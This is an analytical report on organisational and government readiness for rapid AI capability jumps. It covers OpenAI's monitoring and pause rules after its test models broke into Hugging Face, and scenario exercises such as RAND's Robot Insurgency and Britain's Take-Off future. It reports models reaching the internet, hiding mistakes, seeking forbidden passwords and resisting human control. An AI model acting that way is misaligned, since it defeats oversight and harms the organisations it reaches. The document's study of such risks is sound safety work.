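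The June alert probably looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Staff who test hacking models must expect suspicious activity, and OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But stopping one test for a day disrupts little work, so it is worth doing even if the alert is unreliable.

A scenario exercise about a model escaping during a test might have helped the on-call staff recognise the start of the escape in June. They would also have needed the authority to stop the test and a rule that favoured using that authority.

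### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced such a rule by August. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June test, which continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, would have stopped unless somebody could show that it was safe.

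The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In November, OpenAI described further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

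In theory, these changes shorten detection and decision to an hour at most for a serious alert, and the first step of mobilisation to less than a minute. But these figures are targets and technical limits. On-call staff may take longer if they have to stop a training run worth millions of dollars at three in the morning, and an unannounced drill would measure the delay.

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which models had, for example, hidden mistakes, looked for passwords they were not allowed to use or uploaded files to the public internet. The earliest case had occurred the previous October, about 11 months before the public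 learned of it.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies go on a slower track. The new targets therefore probably don't cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, the kind that outsiders most need to hear about, although OpenAI may give an initial notice. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that AI capabilities had "grown faster than we expected", but that the company also had things of its own to fix.

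### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the break-in. They wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the warnings in May and June and the entire response. The public therefore has an outside account of how the models behaved, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided.

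Anthropic's policy lets outsiders see more, but guarantees external review only in some cases. Reviewers would receive the whole risk report, redacted only for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to work towards making external review a regular practice.

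For readiness, the review should come before that threshold. Anthropic accepts in its policy that the case for safety may at first rest heavily on what models cannot do, and that developers will need other evidence as the risk grows. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, a jump in capability removes that protection, and reviewers who start only then have little time to find out whether the other safeguards are good enough.

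### Rehearsing the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

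The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives assumed that Democrats would move fast to restrict AI after a disaster, and they wanted to influence the resulting laws. An OpenAI spokesperson said that teams at the company "work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and don't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

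Better-informed legislators might well pass better laws after a crisis, but these exercises prepare companies for the political consequences of a disaster and would not help restore electricity. Some historians similarly see Shell's oil scenarios as an attempt to influence governments more than a preparation for an embargo. OpenAI's statement may refer to other exercises that do rehearse containment. OpenAI did not say how often it runs them or what resulted, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them led to a new authority, budget or procedure.

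### The end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The team assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and worked to reduce them. OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *Financial Times* report recounted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

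Other groups are continuing the work, with different teams responsible for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

He has a point, because leaders can easily reject the work of a separate team, as they did at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model are more likely to hear about a jump early and may find it easier to stop a training run. The danger is that nobody combines what different teams know. Before the July break-in, one internal team saw the models reach the internet in May and on-call staff handled the alert in June, but the leaders of incident response did not understand the pattern. A company that spreads preparedness over several teams needs someone whose job is to connect their findings. The Safety Advisory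 Group could do this, but its main task under the 2025 framework is to review models and safeguards, not to run a response.

### Legal duties

Some of these practices are now mandatory. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and to report serious incidents within days. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

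OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for these duties, has a section on how the company detects, investigates and reports incidents. OpenAI also commits under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That is a long gap, because the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 7 points in six months.

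The reporting deadlines begin only once a developer knows about an incident, so they can't make it notice one sooner. They also may not apply where the danger is greatest. The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, said most existing rules don't cover models that companies use only internally, and called the rules "fundamentally limited" for that reason.

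### Flexible promises or binding rules

Developers have serious arguments for flexibility. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found that detailed rules worked poorly over time, because the three-month interval produced worse tests and the sixfold buffer depended on a prediction that nobody could make. GovAI's analysts think that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow.

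Critics answer that if a company can rewrite its own promise, the promise is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the changes were small and a few strengthened oversight, but a bank regulator would not let a bank revise its own stress test so easily. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Texas congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Security researchers told Kahn and Forlini that the case strengthened the argument for binding safety protocols and outside audits.

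Anthropic's main argument supports binding rules, because a law that applied to every developer would remove the fear of pausing alone. The company accepts this, writing that outside bodies governing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into effect. OpenAI has moved in the same direction since July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

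The developers are right that a law should not fix a particular benchmark or buffer, since either could be out of date within months. Lawmakers could instead regulate the response by requiring every developer to name the person who can stop a training run, to pause by default after a serious alert, and to hold an unannounced drill each year in front of an outside observer, who would publish how long it took to stop the model.

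## Government scenarios and exercises on rapid AI progress

Governments usually learn of a jump in AI capability after the developer does, and they own few of the models and computers involved. They can still prepare their own part of the response by settling who will make decisions, what powers those people will have and what information they will use. In recent years, officials in Britain, Canada, the United States and continental Europe have used scenarios and exercises to work on these questions.

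The exercises have identified plausible gaps, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for treating an AI incident as a national crisis. None appears to have measured whether the governments involved would now respond faster.

### Britain's five futures

The British project is the closest of these to scenario planning in the strict sense. A government team wrote a first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026.

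The 2023 team picked five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations (2⁵). It dropped the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the team separated job losses from the adoption of AI, making six uncertainties, and scored each future from 1 to 5 on all of them:

| | AI capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
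|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a score of 1 for AI capability means systems well beyond those of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress is equally slow in Open Frontier, but freely available models nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote employee does. People stay involved in most work in Augmented Growth, while unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029, and the leading system resists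 human control without its operators realising.

Of the five futures, only Take-Off includes a large capability jump before 2030, and it combines that jump with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether the speed, the loss of control or the arms race caused the failure. A sixth future with fast progress and good security would help separate these causes.

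The scenarios' dates may also be too late. The Government Office for Science cites METR's tests of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase that implies a doubling every 3.1 months. Elsewhere the Office gives a doubling time of about seven months. In its two middle scenarios, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or more. If a month is 160 working hours, models would complete month-long tasks by about April 2028 at the slower rate and by early 2027 at the faster one.

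Neither date is a forecast for office work in general, because METR's tests cover well-defined software tasks, and the Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios don't extrapolate from any one benchmark. Still, officials who treat a 2030 scenario as four years away could start preparing too late. British departments could test a Take-Off scenario that arrives two years early, much as Shell's planners tested an oil crisis that came 5 or 15 years late.

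Some of what the scenarios describe has already begun to happen. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then act as attackers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face 26 days after the scenarios came out, though they did far less damage than those in the scenario.

### Leaving out the government's own response

The five futures leave out anything the UK government might do about AI, because people can test a policy against a future only if that future doesn't already contain one. The invented bank left its own actions out of its narratives for the same reason. The Government Office for Science also gives no probabilities for the futures.

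This makes the scenarios flexible, but it leaves each department to prepare for a crisis by working out who would act, what they would need and which signposts to watch. The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises. In "backcasting", officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they check a policy against all five futures. In a shock exercise, they ask what they would do if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected happened. Shock exercises are the best suited to capability jumps and the only ones meant to produce contingency plans.

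The scenarios could also fill a gap in the National Capabilities Assessment, which Mengesha and colleagues say has no AI scenarios to test against.

According to the Government Office for Science, departments have used the 2023 set of scenarios widely and keep asking for it. But no public decision, budget or plan seems to credit either set. The best-documented user is the Department of Health and Social Care. It kept the three scenarios with the most advanced AI, extended them further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about them. It then used the interviews to improve the scenarios.

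The department wanted to find weak points in its strategies and identify actions that would work in several futures, but its published case study includes neither. The department also dropped both futures in which AI progress slows. That makes sense for a study of the pressures that advanced AI would put on hospitals, but it means the department can't tell which preparations would be wasted if progress slowed.

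A lack of published decisions is only weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect, because civil servants often change a draft without recording why. The Government Office for Science could find out with little effort by asking each department to record which decision it tested against them and what it changed.

### A day in Ottawa

Canada's exercise was smaller and paid more attention to extreme futures. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

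The organisers combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, giving 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers favoured extreme combinations because these are harder to handle and governments neglect them. Three of the five scenarios they chose involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all mental tasks. Several actors control such systems in the first, a single actor controls them in the second, and nobody can control them in the third. The other two scenarios describe AI that has stalled and AI that is advanced but still below human level overall.

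This selection suits the study of capability jumps better than the British one, but it leaves out an intermediate stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped AGI because they expect that stage to be brief. If they are right, it may also be the last period in which a government could respond effectively, so it deserves its own scenario.

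They conclude that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible not to. Canada can't carry out many of their recommendations alone, including arms control between the leading AI powers and a halt to AGI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. An official who leaves such a workshop frightened but with nothing to do is in much the same position as the managers of Beta Co. A single government could act on a few of the recommendations, such as protecting computer systems and deciding in advance where to limit automation.

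Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary. The report doesn't bind the Privy Council Office, and no Canadian decision seems to have cited it.

### A RAND crisis in two turns

Instead of comparing several futures, RAND's "Day After" exercises put players into a single crisis that has already begun. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of one such exercise, which began in spring 2025. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players take the roles of cabinet members on the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who chairs the meeting. An expert briefs them at the start of each turn:

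| | Turn 1 | Turn 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **What players learn** | A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks | AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories |
| **What they don't know** | Who did it | What the agents are trying to achieve |
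| **What they must advise the president** | How to respond without knowing the attacker, and how to prevent another attack | What to do now, and whether their first advice still holds |

Players' advice depended mainly on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

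An example with invented figures shows how such protective steps could make it better to wait for proof. Suppose that China and a rogue AI agent are equally likely to be responsible. The right response limits the damage to 20 units and the wrong one leads to 100, so acting at once means an expected damage of 60. Waiting for proof adds 10 units a day. If proof takes a week, as it did in the exercise, waiting leads to 20 + 70 = 90, and the president would do better to guess. But if protective steps cut the daily damage to 3 units, waiting leads to 20 + 21 = 41 and becomes the better choice.

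All four groups wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. They also didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. Players also disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

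The exercise's design produced some of these findings. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI, and they wrote the second turn in advance, so the crisis got worse whatever the players advised. Any group that faces an unknown attacker will ask for better ways to identify attackers. The clash between confronting China and cooperating with it is more informative because it came from the players' own reasoning.

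Of the 50 people who played in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. In the third run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Findings attributed to "all exercises" therefore partly reflect what analysts think a cabinet would need.

### The rest of the RAND series

Robot Insurgency starts with an attack, but a government may first hear of a capability jump from a claim it can't check. In the Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, players learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

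In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players first needed to judge whether such claims were true. The players' advice then followed their existing views. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. How urgent the decision seemed to players also depended on how they defined AGI.

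A real cabinet would probably split in a similar way. The exercise revealed the disagreement, but RAND doesn't appear to have asked players for their views beforehand, so nobody can tell whether two hours of discussion changed anyone's mind. Phadnis and colleagues asked participants for their views before and after their transport workshops, and RAND could do the same in a few minutes.

In the Viral Uplift exercise, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. This is a sensible investment because it would also help against natural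 outbreaks. But planners knew about the need long before AI could design viruses, so the exercise mainly gives them a reason to act sooner.

Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift study, says the series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise and that RAND plans to combine the lessons of all the scenarios. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs, but RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. A combined analysis would be more convincing if it covered every simulation, including those in which players found nothing new.

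### Three cabinets without a threshold

RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run the exercises most relevant to triggers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

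In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded and publicly backed its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The government also depends on the company's account of how dangerous the model is. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Any influence the government had over the first company is now of little use, because anyone can download the rival model.

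The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

The debate over thresholds counts as decision time in the sum that defines readiness, and a government can shorten it with very little effort by setting thresholds in advance. This delay is better evidence for triggers than anything from the American exercises, because it occurred during play and the players were senior officials. But no group had a threshold, so we can't tell how much time one would have saved. Officials with a threshold might have spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had crossed it.

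### Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford built the game Intelligence Rising to show how a race between AI developers might unfold over years, which an exercise about a single crisis can't do. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between two lines of AI development, and it may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

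*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. In these games, companies promised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams generally aligned by nationality, and a side losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements were rare without pressure from the top, and government policy tended to be slow and reactive.

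The rules may explain part of that last pattern, since a government that can take only two actions a turn will fall behind events. The facilitators also had a lot of influence. Three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the analysis, and during play they decided how safe an advanced AI system was or whether a government could nationalise a company. They acknowledge this and brought in a fourth researcher to lead the review, but they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

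A standard statistical correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of the variation between games came from the facilitator's habits, and each of the three ran about 14 games. The number of independent games to which the 43 are equivalent would then be:

*43 / (1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 9*

The 30% is invented, but a much smaller figure would still make a difference. At 10%, the 43 games would be worth about 18.

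The players were mostly students, researchers, and staff of think tanks and companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no government body among the types of group, though they put three games under "other". The game therefore shows how informed outsiders expect governments to behave in a race. That is useful for finding questions but is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. A study of the game's effect on participants was still unpublished in 2024.

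### Writing the policy into the story

The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*, also runs a tabletop exercise. It values the exercise because players pursue the goals of their roles, so the resulting stories contain few missed opportunities. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same idea to written proposals. It recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests.

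The group describes planning a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then noticing that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for that didn't exist. It revised the story to include a crash programme to build the technology, and changed its own policy priorities. Few other organisations have described so clearly how a scenario changed a specific plan, although this plan was for a publication rather than a government.

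The bank could apply the method to its trigger for three-day patching. In the scenario, a freely downloadable model starts building attacks from published fixes, and the head of security orders staff to install every fix within three days. The attackers then notice that banks patch quickly, so they attack on the first day. The bank would need an extra measure, such as disconnecting its most exposed systems until it has installed the fix.

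Scenario scrutiny differs from scenario planning because it examines one plan in depth instead of comparing several futures. The AI Futures Project considers the main danger to be anchoring, or relying too much on the story one has written. It recommends policies that would also work in other futures, and it concedes that a good story isn't enough to justify a policy. A skilled writer can probably find a future in which almost any policy succeeds, and people don't always follow their incentives. The method is therefore more useful for rejecting weak plans than for choosing between good ones.

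### American lawmakers against an AI opponent

Most of these exercises had no opponent who could react. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a closed-door war game for members of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on China. Staff also took part, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), which announced the event, said the game would examine what happens if China gets AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

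CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game set in the summer of 2027, when China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise and prepares to attack the transport networks that American forces would need. Lawmakers from both parties played Washington, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side placed tokens on ten targets, five traditional ones such as ports and railways and five linked to AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

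The lawmakers spread their defences widely in the first move, and Red Kraken concentrated on west coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second move, it attacked ports again, along with the software and services that connect shipping companies with their customers. In the third, it attacked undefended AI logistics software, corrupting the information that people used to make decisions.

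CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender has neglected, but the game's rules may have made that result almost inevitable. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and Red Kraken sees the defence before it attacks. If the lawmakers put two tokens on every target, Red Kraken can put five on each of four targets and win all four, while the lawmakers win nothing. If the lawmakers put five tokens on each of four targets, they keep those four, but Red Kraken can win the other six with three tokens each. Real attackers can often probe defences too, so the rule may be realistic, but the game then illustrates an assumption about attackers instead of testing it.

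With an AI opponent, CSIS could run the same game against hundreds of teams and find out which defences usually work. It is harder to establish whether the AI plays as Beijing would. CSIS notes that the AI's moves resembled past Chinese operations, but the AI had learned from those operations. At Newport, American officers played the Japanese side as Americans would, and a model that has learned from the past may similarly miss a new Chinese strategy.

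After the game, CSIS urged Congress to fund more games with AI agents and extend grants to states and cities. It also wanted a lasting renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress has been renewing through short extensions. A token game can draw attention to ports, but it isn't evidence that a grant programme should run until 2035. CSIS would also benefit from some of the extra games it recommends.

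Congressman Michael McCaul called the game an important exercise and said it followed extensive briefings from the private sector, in a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If members now vote differently, it will be hard to tell whether the game or the briefings caused the change.

### What the exercises can establish

| | Players | Could their choices change what happened? |
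|---|---|---|
| **Ottawa workshop** | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | No |
| **Robot Insurgency** | 50 people in four runs, a third of them with government experience | No, RAND wrote both turns in advance |
| **Viral Uplift** | 119 officials, analysts and other experts in ten runs | No, same format |
| **European exercises** | 45 to 60 senior officials in three runs | No, same format |
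| **Intelligence Rising** | Mostly students, researchers and staff of think tanks and companies, in 43 games | Yes, as the facilitator judged |
| **Lawmakers' game** | Members and staff of two House committees | Yes, through the token rules |

None of these projects appears to have used a control group, followed participants to see what they did later, or timed a real action such as disconnecting a system. They recorded what people said and which problems they ran into, so they provide evidence about the early steps from a scenario to a better response, but little about the later ones.

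The organisers can fairly argue that finding a gap is useful in itself. If cabinet members ask for a list of infrastructure to disconnect first and nobody in government has one, a single exercise has shown the gap exists, and no control group is needed to confirm it. An exercise can reveal this before a crisis does, and it takes only two hours of a few officials' time.

The argument is strongest for gaps that somebody then checks. Players in Robot Insurgency believed that the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack, but most of them were outside government, and any such plan might be secret. The argument is weaker for long lists. Smith and colleagues list seven response capabilities and five playbooks. They name three priorities, including a detailed response plan, but give no costs. Britain also had a long list after its main pandemic exercise and left most of it unfinished.

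RAND's exercises don't show whether a remedy would work. Officials lost time without an agreed threshold, but this doesn't prove that a threshold would have saved it. RAND could test this by splitting each group of officials in two, giving one half an agreed threshold, and timing how long each half takes to order a response. Sessions in three countries would not be enough, because even if the threshold made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that the half with the threshold was faster in all three. With five sessions, the chance of it being faster in all of them falls to about 3%.

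Smith and colleagues have proposed later runs of Robot Insurgency in which players could identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If RAND assigned these advantages at random and kept the rest of the scenario fixed, it could learn which investment helps most. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly over the first four runs.

Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to assess AI models for themselves. This agreement is encouraging but easy to overrate, because RAND designed all of these exercises, with similar two-turn scripts in which the government knows less than it needs to.

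### Which gaps have closed

None of the main gaps has clearly closed, though governments and companies have made progress on some. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* that the US and Chinese governments planned to discuss the risks of their most powerful models. Talks could lead to such a channel, but officials would also need named contacts and a line that works during a cyberattack.

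Governments have also begun to get more information from developers. Laws in the EU and California now require reports of serious incidents, and the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures by early August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticised the White House's approach as "ad-hoc", which suggests that the standing procedure players had asked for was still missing.

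Most of the progress on shutting down particular systems has come from a company, OpenAI, which can reportedly halt a research model in under a minute. That doesn't help with robots, power stations or a model that somebody has already downloaded. None of the three European governments seems to have announced a threshold for an AI crisis. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were pending in the US Congress in mid-September, so they had not yet given anyone new powers.

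Where governments did act, the exercises were probably not the main reason. The White House's talks with companies became public two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the cybersecurity bills that CSIS recommended had been before Congress since June, a month before the lawmakers took part in the exercise.

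## The response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 as a test of readiness

In April 2026, governments and banks had to respond to a real jump in AI capability. Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in software nearly everyone uses. Within days, financial regulators in several countries met with their banks.

Organisations responded quickly mainly because they already knew whom to call. Existing networks and general resilience rules shaped the early response, and there is little sign that AI scenarios did. The Bank of England published its scenarios for AI and cyberattacks three months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced.

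### Why the model surprised people

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

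The bigger surprise was that the model could turn flaws into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, built working attacks from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The model also widened the range of people who could attack, since engineers with no security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

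Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in 2025, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software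 that other AI tools had already scanned, learned of only one minor flaw.

The restricted release gave defenders time they badly needed. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company apparently decided on the restriction case by case.

### The first three months

| Date | Days since announcement | Action | What existed beforehand |
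|---|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | 0 | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank chiefs | Established contacts, and a bankers' meeting in Washington |
| **22 April** | 15 | A British industry group, CMORG, calls the financial sector "prepared" | A standing network, with two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks |
| **15 May** | 38 | UK authorities tell firms what steps to take | General resilience rules |
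| **2 June** | 56 | US president orders a clearing house for software flaws | No such clearing house |
| **4 June** | 58 | CMORG publishes guidance | The same network, and advice already in circulation |
| **7 July** | 91 | Bank of England publishes its assessment, with three scenarios | General cyber stress tests, and AI scenarios still in preparation |
| **9 July** | 93 | The Bank's governor tells Parliament that recovery standards may be inadequate | General resilience rules |

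Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) both date the American meeting to 7 April, the day of the announcement. The speed was partly coincidental. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group, and the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that the Treasury secretary simply "brought them over". Anthropic had also talked to American officials before the announcement. Bloomberg's account mentions no earlier exercise, such as RAND's Cyber Surprise, that might have prepared them.

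A warning is only useful if the banks can act on it. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to install fixes faster, check their suppliers and limit access to their systems, and noted that none of this was new. The clearing house, meant to help organisations coordinate reports of flaws and their fixes, was a new response capability, but it would have been more useful in April. By the time the president signed the order described in Covington's *Eight Key Considerations for Lawyers Addressing Cyber Risks Posed by Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

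Britain had a standing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), so nobody had to decide who should attend or chair meetings about Mythos. CMORG brings together the heads of the eight largest banks, other financial companies, the Treasury, the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. By 13 April, Mythos was on the agenda for the next meetings of CMORG and its AI taskforce (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026)).

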